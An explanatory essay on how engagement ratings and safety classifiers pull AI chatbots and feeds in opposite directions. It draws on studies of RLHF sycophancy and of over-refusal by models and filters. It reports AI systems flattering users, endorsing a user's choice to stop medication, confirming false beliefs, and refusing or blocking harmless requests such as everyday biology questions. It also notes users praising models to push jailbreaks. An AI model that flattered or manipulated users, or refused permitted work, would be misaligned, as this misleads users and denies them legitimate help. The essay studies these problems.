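# When engagement signals and safety classifiers pull one AI product in opposite directions

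## What are the two signals, and where in a product do they meet?

Many AI products, from chatbots to social media feeds, contain one component that learns what users like and another that looks for harm. An engagement signal is any measure of what users do or like that a company uses to train its product or to rank or select the product's outputs. Examples include thumbs-up ratings, clicks, session length and return visits. A safety classifier is a model that estimates how likely a prompt or an output is to break a safety rule. A high estimate can trigger a block, a warning, a lower place in a feed or a penalty during training. The two components often score the same text, and often in opposite directions.

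Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has decided to stop taking her prescribed medicine, and asks it to say it is proud of her. The chatbot could warmly endorse the plan and congratulate her on taking charge of her own body. It could offer honest help by asking why she wants to stop, explaining that stopping some medicines abruptly is dangerous, and suggesting that she call her doctor or pharmacist before she skips a dose. Or it could refuse to discuss medical matters. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* relays a BBC report of a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for coming off medication. This followed OpenAI's release of an unusually flattering update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

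A model that predicts thumbs-ups would probably rank the endorsement first, because she asked for praise, then the honest help, then the refusal. A safety classifier would rank the endorsement last and give the other two similar scores. It might score the refusal as slightly safer, because a reply with no medical content can't contain bad medical advice. If so, neither system would rank the honest help first, though a doctor presumably would.

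### The working parts

Preference data record which of two or more outputs a person chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several ways to collect them. Paid annotators may rate a pair of answers on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, and developers then reduce the rating to a single winner. Chatbot users sometimes see two answers side by side and pick one. The thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply is cruder because it rates one answer without comparing it to another. Some companies train on these clicks, while others use them only to compare models.

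Developers train a reward model on such records so that it can score answers nobody has rated. They fit the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer people will prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formula, in which the chance that a person prefers an answer with score *a* to one with score *b* is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores mean even odds, a one-point lead means about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means about 88%.

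These predictions can be wrong about what people like. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared ways of turning down a request and found that users most preferred partial help, but reward models often ranked it last. So a real reward model might rank the honest answer about the medicine below the flat refusal, even if the user herself would not.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to further train a language model that can already follow instructions. The language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores substitute for the judgments of the people whose choices trained the reward model, and they reflect those people's biases. One such bias is toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense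 of accuracy or the user's interests. Lambert counts it among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

The safety classifier is usually separate and simpler. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, describes a classifier in its post on user wellbeing as a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. In an article on nuclear safeguards, Anthropic compares it to the labeller behind an email spam filter. Like a spam filter, a classifier produces an estimate, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the product acts on it. A low threshold catches more harm but also stops more harmless text.

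An A/B test is an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests a candidate model this way on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which of two answers users choose, and patterns of use. All three are engagement signals, aggregated across users.

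### Four meeting points

The signals meet earliest in the training reward. OpenAI scores each trial answer on several criteria, including correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the relative weights shape how the model behaves. If approval carries enough weight, a warm endorsement earns a higher total score than honest help, and the model becomes more likely to write such answers in every conversation, though no single conversation shows that a tradeoff was made.

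Developers can keep approval from outweighing harm in this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI method that combines the scores so that a severe violation gets no reward even if it is helpful, and a safe but useless refusal gets little. The method trains the model to choose between a full answer, a "safe-completion" that keeps to general guidance, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. The safe-completion is close to the honest help in the medicine example, and it has a fair chance of scoring highest under this reward.

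Once a model is in use, the two signals meet at the filter on live inputs and outputs. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that Anthropic can run many classifiers at once, each monitoring a specific type of harm. A detection can trigger added instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. The engagement signal has no direct effect on this decision, but it shaped the answer that the classifier scores during earlier training. The user gets that answer unchanged unless the score is above the threshold, in which case the user gets a different answer or none.

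Some interventions don't fully favor either signal. When Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm fires, a banner with helplines and other support appears on the page without replacing Claude's words. What a filter is built to detect matters as much as its threshold. A filter built only for malware and weapons instructions will let through praise for stopping a medicine. Filters can also influence training, because Anthropic's staff can update the reward models when its detection systems flag a recurring problem.

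Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, used X's published code to trace how the social network builds its main timeline. For each visit, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, ranks them by how the user is likely to engage with them, and removes posts flagged as unsafe both before and after ranking. The ranking score is a weighted sum. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives weights of 13.5 for a predicted reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and reports that X reduced the reply weight to 5 in its August 2026 weights.

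A hypothetical pair of posts shows how much such a weight can affect ranking. Suppose a quarrelsome post has a 10% chance of drawing a reply and a 10% chance of a like, while a pleasant one has a 4% chance of a reply, 10% of a repost and 60% of a like. With the old weights, the quarrelsome post leads by 1.40 to 0.94. If the reply weight drops to 5 and the other two stay the same, the pleasant post leads by 0.60 to 0.55, even though no safety classifier has changed its estimate of either post.

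Facebook mixes the signals more closely. Meta, its owner, uses more than 100 prediction models to order the feed. Most predict whether a user will like, share, watch or otherwise value a post. Meta also predicts whether a post is problematic and should reach fewer people, and it combines all these predictions before setting the order. Lowering an item's rank without removing it is called demotion. A demoted post may still rank fairly high if enough people want to see it. An app with many chatbot characters faces the same choice when it orders its directory. It can place a character that keeps people talking for hours at the top, demote it or remove it.

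Outsiders can rarely tell which signal prevails for a given post. Meta says less about how it spots problematic content, to keep people from gaming the system. Bekavac and Mayer found that the components of X that filter posts and rank the rest were among the hardest to inspect. They counted 13 places where the running code depends on something X did not release.

The last place the two signals meet is the decision whether to launch a new version. The people deciding look at A/B test results and safety evaluations, and whichever they put first determines what every user gets. OpenAI lets some safety evaluations block a launch, though in May 2025 it described these as mostly concerned with direct harm by malicious users. Product teams use the term "guardrail metric" for a measure that must not get worse while another improves. Where no such measure covers a problem, good user numbers can decide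 the launch, as they did when OpenAI released the April 2025 update of GPT-4o despite the doubts of some of its testers. Averages make this easier, because a version that pleases most people and harms a few can look like an improvement in an A/B test.

### Why the signals disagree

Neither signal is a fully reliable measure of what is good for the user. Lambert calls the reward in RLHF a proxy objective. It correlates with what developers care about, but if training pushes on it too hard, the real goal improves for a while and then gets worse. Meta concedes that no single prediction perfectly measures a post's value to a person. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback, which strongly suggests that the company thinks a thumbs-up records something more fleeting.

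The classifier's score is a proxy too. It estimates whether a text fits a description of harmful text, which is different from whether anyone will be harmed. Dai and colleagues had annotators label an exchange safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. That standard is sensible for spotting danger, but it doesn't measure what a person loses when they don't get a useful answer.

Both signals can be wrong, so a disagreement between them doesn't by itself show which one to believe. They can disagree because the user wants something harmful to herself or somebody else. Dai and colleagues give the example of a person who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and warns of the legal risks, while the other gives a full and well-organised response. The second answer is more helpful and the first is more harmless, so the two rankings are opposite even though neither is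 mistaken. The approval score correctly reflects what the person wanted, but that isn't a reason to provide it.

In other cases, the user cannot see the harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate body of user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received thumbs-ups at an above-baseline rate. Most users who had evidently adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them and expressed no regret. Their ratings may have been sincere, but users cannot mark a conversation down for harm they have not noticed.

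Classifiers can also cause false refusals, in which an acceptable request is refused or blocked. Lambert's example is a chatbot that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, because it would be unethical to harm a process "or any other living being". That refusal came from the chatbot itself, not a separate filter, but any component that reacts to alarming words can make the same error. Yuan and colleagues show that judging requests by their apparent intent fails in both directions. They asked o3, an older OpenAI model, for the same technical details on igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two wordings. It fully answered the neutral version and refused the one that sounded more sinister, and it is hard to see how both replies could have been right.

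User reactions alone don't distinguish correct refusals from false ones, because people complain about both. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on the way users respond in real conversations, therefore uses another AI model to judge whether each refused request was harmful.

The user with the medicine could belong to any of these groups. She may know the risk and want to be cheered on anyway. She may not realize that she feels well because of the medicine. Or her doctor may already have agreed that she can stop, in which case she should get a warm reply and a classifier that penalizes congratulations is mistaken. Her message and both scores could be the same in all three cases.

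## Why do people give high ratings to answers that a safety component would penalize?

A rating records how an answer seemed to one person soon after they read it, but the harm a safety component is meant to detect may come weeks later or fall on somebody else. We should therefore expect some harmful answers to get high ratings. Researchers have measured how approval relates to harm in chatbot logs, experiments on advice and votes on refusals.

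### Half a million rated conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion risk, which they call "disempowerment potential". A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could leave a user with false beliefs, for example because the chatbot agrees that her neighbors are spying on her. It has value judgment distortion potential if she lets the chatbot decide moral questions for her, such as whether her partner is a bad person. It has action distortion potential if she hands over decisions that depend on her values, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

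The 1.5 million Claude conversations came from a single week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those where the user showed malicious intent. A larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Its grades fell within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, which is a fairly loose standard for a scale with only four levels. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Most often, Claude endorsed a falsehood the user already suspected was true, with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user built on the endorsement. Claude rarely invented the falsehoods itself.

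The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Risky conversations received a higher-than-usual share of thumbs-ups for all three kinds of potential and across subject areas.

The share of thumbs-ups was again above the baseline when users had evidently adopted false beliefs, but well below it when they had acted against their own values or made moral judgments that weren't really theirs. Some users in the second group had sent a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

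This contrast comes partly from the method, because the classifier recognized distorted actions and judgments largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. But for the same reason, the contrast shows that users do give a thumbs-down to harmful conversations once they have noticed the harm.

All these ratings come from one company's users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked forty useful replies and overlooked a bad one. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. People who discuss their personal troubles may just be generous raters, although the consistency across subject areas is some evidence against that.

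Companies don't have to train on raw thumbs-ups, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one 32 times, and the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from batches of up to 32.

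A larger batch gives the preference model more influence, because it has more answers to choose from. As batches grew, the share of disempowering answers among the winners would rise if the model favored them and fall if it penalized them. The share changed little. That is more reassuring than the raw ratings, but still not very reassuring, because the researchers had selected these prompts for their risk and a model meant to favor harmless answers hardly reduced the share of disempowering ones. The test did not address what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on user ratings.

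### Experiments with flattering advice

Logs aren't enough to establish that flattery causes high ratings, because users who receive flattery may differ from those who don't. Randomly assigning flattery in an experiment avoids this problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

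To check how common the behavior is, the researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

Two of the experiments used written scenarios based on such posts. Participants imagined that they were the person at fault and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds of live chat with a chatbot that took either their side or the opposite side.

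In the live chat, participants who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one. They were also about 10% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. The effects were larger in the written scenarios, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% to 28%. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

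Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the live chat, their ratings of how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions were also 13% higher. If a company ran this experiment as an A/B test and looked only at satisfaction and intent to return, it would launch the flattering version.

A friendly tone did not explain the effect on people's judgment. The researchers rewrote some replies to sound warm and others to sound like a machine, but the tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. When participants were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less and rated its quality lower than that of an identical reply they believed a person had written, but it swayed them just as much. So a low rating doesn't show that an answer had little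 influence.

In the live chat, however, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had also deliberately asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had presumably behaved quite well and were right to give a poor rating to a chatbot that condemned them anyway. The written scenarios are stronger on this point because the forum had judged the person to be at fault.

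None of the experiments included a neutral reply, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they prefer it to tactful, balanced advice. Soon after a single exchange, participants reported what they intended to do, so it is unknown whether they later apologized or went back to the chatbot.

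### How people and AI judges rate refusals

A safety component will often score refusals well, so it matters how users rate them. Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The visitor learns which models they were only after voting.

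In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier distinguished refusals on ethical grounds, such as "this may be harmful", from refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of access to current news, and from answers that carried a caveat but still addressed the request. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) then had two AI models judge the same pairs. The table gives the share of comparisons that each type of answer won.

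| Type of answer | Human voters | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 31% | 27% |

The AI judges declared fewer ties, which raises all their percentages, so the percentages are best compared within each column. With human voters, ethical refusals won less than a quarter as often as ordinary answers. With GPT-4o, they won about two-thirds as often. After adjusting for the length of the answers and how closely they matched the prompt, Pasch estimates that refusing on ethical grounds lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with human voters, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was more lenient than the human voters only toward ethical refusals, since both penalized technical refusals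 by about 20 points.

Pasch suggests that the judges favor such refusals because their developers trained them to value safety. That is plausible, though comparing two judges can't establish it. Whatever the reason, developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, and in doing so they change how much a refusal lowers a rating, perhaps without intending to.

Answers with an ethical caveat won about as often as ordinary ones, so Arena voters seem to object mainly to not getting an answer. They were less harsh on refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and engaged with the request. Some of the refused requests were surely harmless, and a voter who marks down such a refusal is right to. The 8% win rate combines these cases with refusals that prevented harm, so it doesn't show that voters want harmful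 answers.

Other experiments also find that people dislike refusals even more than wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (answers the AI made up), and least satisfied with refusals. Explanations made refusals more tolerable. But a system trained on these satisfaction scores would learn to make something up when it didn't know the answer.

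Asking users about ethics instead of satisfaction may not solve the problem. *Let Them Down Easy!* asked participants how ethically appropriate a chatbot's reply was. The way the chatbot responded, from full compliance to different styles of refusal, accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgments. The intent behind the request accounted for only 0.04%, although a safety reviewer would care a great deal whether the person asking meant harm.

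Votes and survey answers might still exaggerate how much refusals matter to people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead estimated how much a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses one user and answers another who made almost the same request. He compared such cases in public chat logs, using only prompts with some sign of risk.

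Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and data source. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. The estimate for one of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Kireyev traces it to users who kept retrying the refused request. A product that treats every extra message as engagement would count these frustrated retries as interest.

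These estimates assume that refused and answered users with matching prompts don't otherwise differ. They also cover only the rest of the conversation, so a user who stopped typing may have come back the next day.

Users also give feedback within the conversation, with comments like "Great job!" In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used an AI model to find such praise, and complaints, in two large collections of chats. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. On reading the examples, the researchers found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In one collection, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its safety rules, and used praise to encourage it to go further. A developer who took this praise as sincere would be training the model on messages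 meant to get around its safety rules.

In the same logs, refusals made up less than 3% of the models' responses, and they were about equally common whether users had praised, complained or done neither. Most complaints were therefore about ordinary failures rather than refusals. However, the automatic labels were unreliable, matching the human choice between praise, complaint and no feedback only about 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations.

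### Why approval and harm go together

The simplest reason is that people can rate an answer before they see its consequences. A user who asks for praise for stopping her medicine can rate the reply that evening, but her symptoms may take weeks to return. Someone who asks for help with an angry message to her sister can rate the draft before her sister has read it. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences of this kind. The sister also has no way to rate the draft. In the advice experiments, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, so the participant had less reason to think about who the advice might hurt.

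Many users also don't realize that an answer is flattering them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. Participants easily spotted blatant tactics such as invasions of privacy, but they often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. In the advice experiments, live-chat participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as others said this of the critical one. They believed they were getting accuracy as well as comfort.

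Other people recognize the manipulation and still accept or prefer it. A minority of participants in the study by Shi and colleagues did so because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people value the belief that they are generous and moral, and seek out whatever supports it. A chatbot that says "you did what's right for you" supports that belief without asking them to change anything. A warning label would do little for people who want the flattery, though it might help those who don't notice it.

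Ratings also come only from people who choose to leave them. A person who regrets a message a week later may never reopen the conversation to change her thumbs-up. The mix of raters can also change. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations over the year they examined, but they could not say why. One possibility they raise is that newer models fail less often at basic tasks. Fewer people would then leave ratings about those failures, and emotional conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback even if people had no more of them.

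Some users know a product is bad for them and use it anyway. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled this conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their model, designed with media feeds in mind, includes a platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only their behavior. Each user has two selves with different preferences. The impulsive self, called System 1, continues whenever the next item is tempting. The reflective self, called System 2, weighs the items' real value against other uses of the time, but decides only when System 1 isn't tempted.

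A simplified version with made-up numbers shows the effect. Suppose the first item in an app is a friend's message, worth 5 points to a user's reflective self, and every further item wastes her time and subtracts 1 point. After each item, the next one tempts her to stay with probability *p*, so she sees *p*/(1 − *p*) further items on average. If *p* is 0.5, she sees one more item and gains 4 points overall. If the platform finds more tempting content and *p* rises to 0.8, she sees four more and gains only 1 point. Her average visit grows from two items to five, but her benefit falls by three-quarters. At 0.9, she would see nine more items and lose 4 points overall, so if she can foresee this, her reflective self deletes the app.

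In such a case, engagement keeps rising as the user becomes less happy, then suddenly falls to zero. But engagement can also rise because the content has become more valuable, which makes the user better off. The model's main result is that higher engagement can mean either higher or lower welfare, depending on what the platform changed to get it. Even a well-meaning platform can therefore make its users worse off if it treats their behavior as proof of what they want.

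The model fits some of the harms in the Claude data better than others. It describes people who act on impulse and wish they hadn't, much like those who regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. But people who have come to believe a conspiracy theory don't fit the model, because they are working from false information and would give the same rating after thinking it over.

### Might users be right to defer?

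A high rating for a directive answer doesn't always indicate a problem. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People often defer to doctors and mechanics, usually with good reason. Under the researchers' definition, deference is disempowering only if it leads a person to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that conflict with her values.

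One synthetic example shows how hard it can be to draw this line. A user has a report due at five and hasn't eaten by one. She is tired and distracted, and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer tells her to stop, eat something immediately and then work for 45 minutes. The other also tells her to eat before returning to the report, but adds that she knows her situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the direct answer at 0.838 and the other at −0.139. Under the usual formula for such scores, that gap means about 73% of people would choose the direct answer.

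The grading model counted the direct answer as supporting disempowerment. But the user had asked for a decision, the stakes were low and the advice was sensible. Asking her another question probably wouldn't have served her better, so the preference model, not the label, seems right here. The researchers report that the grader sometimes graded answers with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase like "but you know best". Some of what their test counts as disempowerment may just be a direct style.

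This defense doesn't cover the most worrying cases. Someone who asks whether her neighbors are spying on her, and gets the reply "CONFIRMED", has not made a considered choice to defer to the chatbot. She thinks it has grounds for its answer, and she would presumably want to know that it has none. The tired user, by contrast, loses nothing by learning how the chatbot arrived at its advice. A reasonable test is whether a person would still be glad of the answer after learning the relevant facts and seeing the results.

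A thumbs-up or a single transcript can't show whether someone is still glad they delegated a decision or has since discovered that it harmed them. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations, which could distinguish the two groups.

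## When is the safety classifier wrong and the user right?

Many people who asked Claude Fable 5 about biology in the summer of 2026 had good reason to be annoyed. Anthropic had launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, including everyday questions about lab results and symptoms, and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did this on purpose because Fable 5 could have given substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

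A patient who gave a thumbs-down after such a switch was right to complain, because her question was harmless and she got a weaker model. Anthropic may also have been right to use the filter, since a filter can be worth having even if most of the people it stops are harmless.

### Why most alarms can be false

When a company sets a classifier's threshold, it trades missed harm against false alarms. It can measure the result with two rates, the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags and the share of harmless ones that it flags. The company can't calculate what share of its flags are correct from these rates alone, because that also depends on the base rate, meaning how common harmful conversations are.

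When few users are at risk, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its error rates seem low. As a made-up example, suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, and in 0.15% of them, or 1,500, the user is at risk of self-harm. The classifier flags 90% of those, which is 1,350, and 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985. Only about 12% of its flags are right. The table adds two variations.

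| Made-up classifier | At-risk users flagged | At-risk users missed | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, with 1% false alarms | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Catches 90%, with 0.1% false alarms | 1,350 | 150 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| Catches 60%, with 0.1% false alarms | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |

The company needs a better classifier to get from the first row to the second. If it only raises the threshold on its current classifier, the result will be more like the third row, with far fewer false alarms but four times as many missed cases.

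A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it replies. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the benchmark is itself a classifier, these figures leave out any harm that both systems missed. Each assessment includes a priority score for human review, so a false alarm may take up a reviewer's time without changing the user's answer.

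How bad a false alarm is matters as much as how often it happens. The first row has about 7.4 false alarms for every correct flag. If every correct flag prevented a harm, the intervention would be worthwhile as long as that harm was more than 7.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A banner with a helpline number easily meets this condition. Ending the conversation might not, particularly if many of the false alarms involve people grieving for a friend who died by suicide.

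Anthropic's biology filter had an extremely high false-alarm rate, which the company defended by saying the harm could be catastrophic. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, adding detailed exemptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The company says the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research but doesn't report what share it catches. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement resembles the second row of the table and how much resembles the third.

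### Why ratings turn against the filter

In the first row, 88% of the people whose conversations the classifier interrupts didn't need the interruption. It inconveniences them without helping them, so their low ratings are fair. Some of the at-risk users will dislike it too, and those it helps may never realize it. The 150 users the classifier misses have no reason to complain about it, and they may like the answers they got.

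Suppose the company runs an A/B test of the thresholds from the first and third rows. The higher threshold spares about 9,000 people a needless interruption, so it will almost certainly get better ratings. It also misses 450 more people at risk, which the ratings won't show. The complaints are good evidence of how often the filter is wrong, but they don't show what it prevents.

Ordinary users may also be the quickest to leave after a refusal. Kireyev measured the effect of refusals by the same version of GPT-4o in two samples of chats. A refusal cut the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in a sample of general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. The two samples may differ in other ways. But if ordinary users do leave more readily, a company that watches its usage figures will mostly see the reactions of people who were less likely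 to be asking for something dangerous.

A company could try to separate justified complaints from unjustified ones by checking whether each refused request was harmful, as *WildReward* does with an AI judge. This works only if the judge is better than the original filter at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A judge that reacts to the same alarming words as the filter would classify false refusals as correct.

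### How often do chatbots refuse harmless requests?

The classic tests of false refusal, XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024), collect prompts that look unsafe but are safe. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on these and several newer collections, counting a response as a refusal only when two AI judges agreed that it was. The models refused almost nothing in XSTest, so it is no longer very informative. But they refused between 15% and 45% of the prompts in FalseReject (2025), depending on the model. Newer collections probably contain more borderline cases, so some of those refusals may be defensible.

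Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports much lower rates on the company's own prompts, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model with and without the system prompt from its Claude.ai website, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts.

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, without system prompt | Safe replies to harmful requests, with system prompt | Refusals of harmless requests, without system prompt | Refusals of harmless requests, with system prompt |
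|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, unsafe replies fell by nearly 5 percentage points and false refusals rose by a third of a point. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how many requests are harmful. If one in a hundred sensitive requests were harmful, the system prompt would cause about seven false refusals for every unsafe reply it prevented. That might still be worthwhile. In longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the system prompt raised Fable 5.1's rate of appropriate handling from 60% to 94%, while the model refused 0.45% of harmless single questions on the subject.

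Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that surround the model in the product. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests in the test without a system prompt, yet at launch its biology classifier blocked almost every biology question. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to another model, whether justified or not. Similarly, Jordan found that classifier blocks accounted for most of Opus 5's refusals on the hardest part of OR-Bench. Some false refusals have evidently moved from the model to its classifiers, so testing the model alone can miss much of what users complain about.

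Cybersecurity remains difficult because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. On cyber-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic reports that the model also refused legitimate ones more often. Fable 5.1's filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more readily than Opus 5's because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

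Other false refusals are simply errors, like the refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that safety training can make these errors more common, because a model that learns to refuse more toxic prompts may also refuse more harmless ones with similar words. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built tests that mark the words that trigger a refusal and include longer conversations, where the context should make a harmless meaning clear. They then tested four Llama models with three corrections that need no retraining. The models answered substantially more of the safe prompts and largely kept their protections against unsafe ones.

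### Who gets the false alarms?

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between users. If 5% of users face a 10% rate and everyone else faces about 0.5%, the average is about 1%, but about half of all false alarms fall on that 5%. The problem would barely show in a satisfaction score averaged over all users.

Some classifiers make their errors unevenly. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports an audit of five widely used commercial services for detecting hateful text. The services relied heavily on words that name groups, such as "Blacks", "Jews", "Gays" and "Muslims", so they tended to flag plain descriptions of these groups, replies that opposed hate speech, dialects, and reclaimed slurs. They also missed hate speech that used coded language instead of naming its target, especially when aimed at LGBTQIA+ people and people with disabilities. Changing the threshold does not fix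 this, because lowering it flags more innocent posts by members of these groups and raising it lets through more abuse of them.

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) compares how five language models and gender-queer annotators label reclaimed slurs. The models often marked these words as harmful when the annotators, who know how their community uses them, did not. Here the users are better judges than the classifier, and a developer would be wrong to dismiss their complaints as a taste for harmful content.

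The evidence on images is thinner. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which four participants examined a hypothetical classifier for sexually explicit images. They worried that such systems associate queerness with sex and so remove drag performers and transgender creators regardless of context. Creators could lose their income without learning what triggered the removal, while the platform still benefits from the engagement their work brings. These informed concerns do not establish how often such removals happen.

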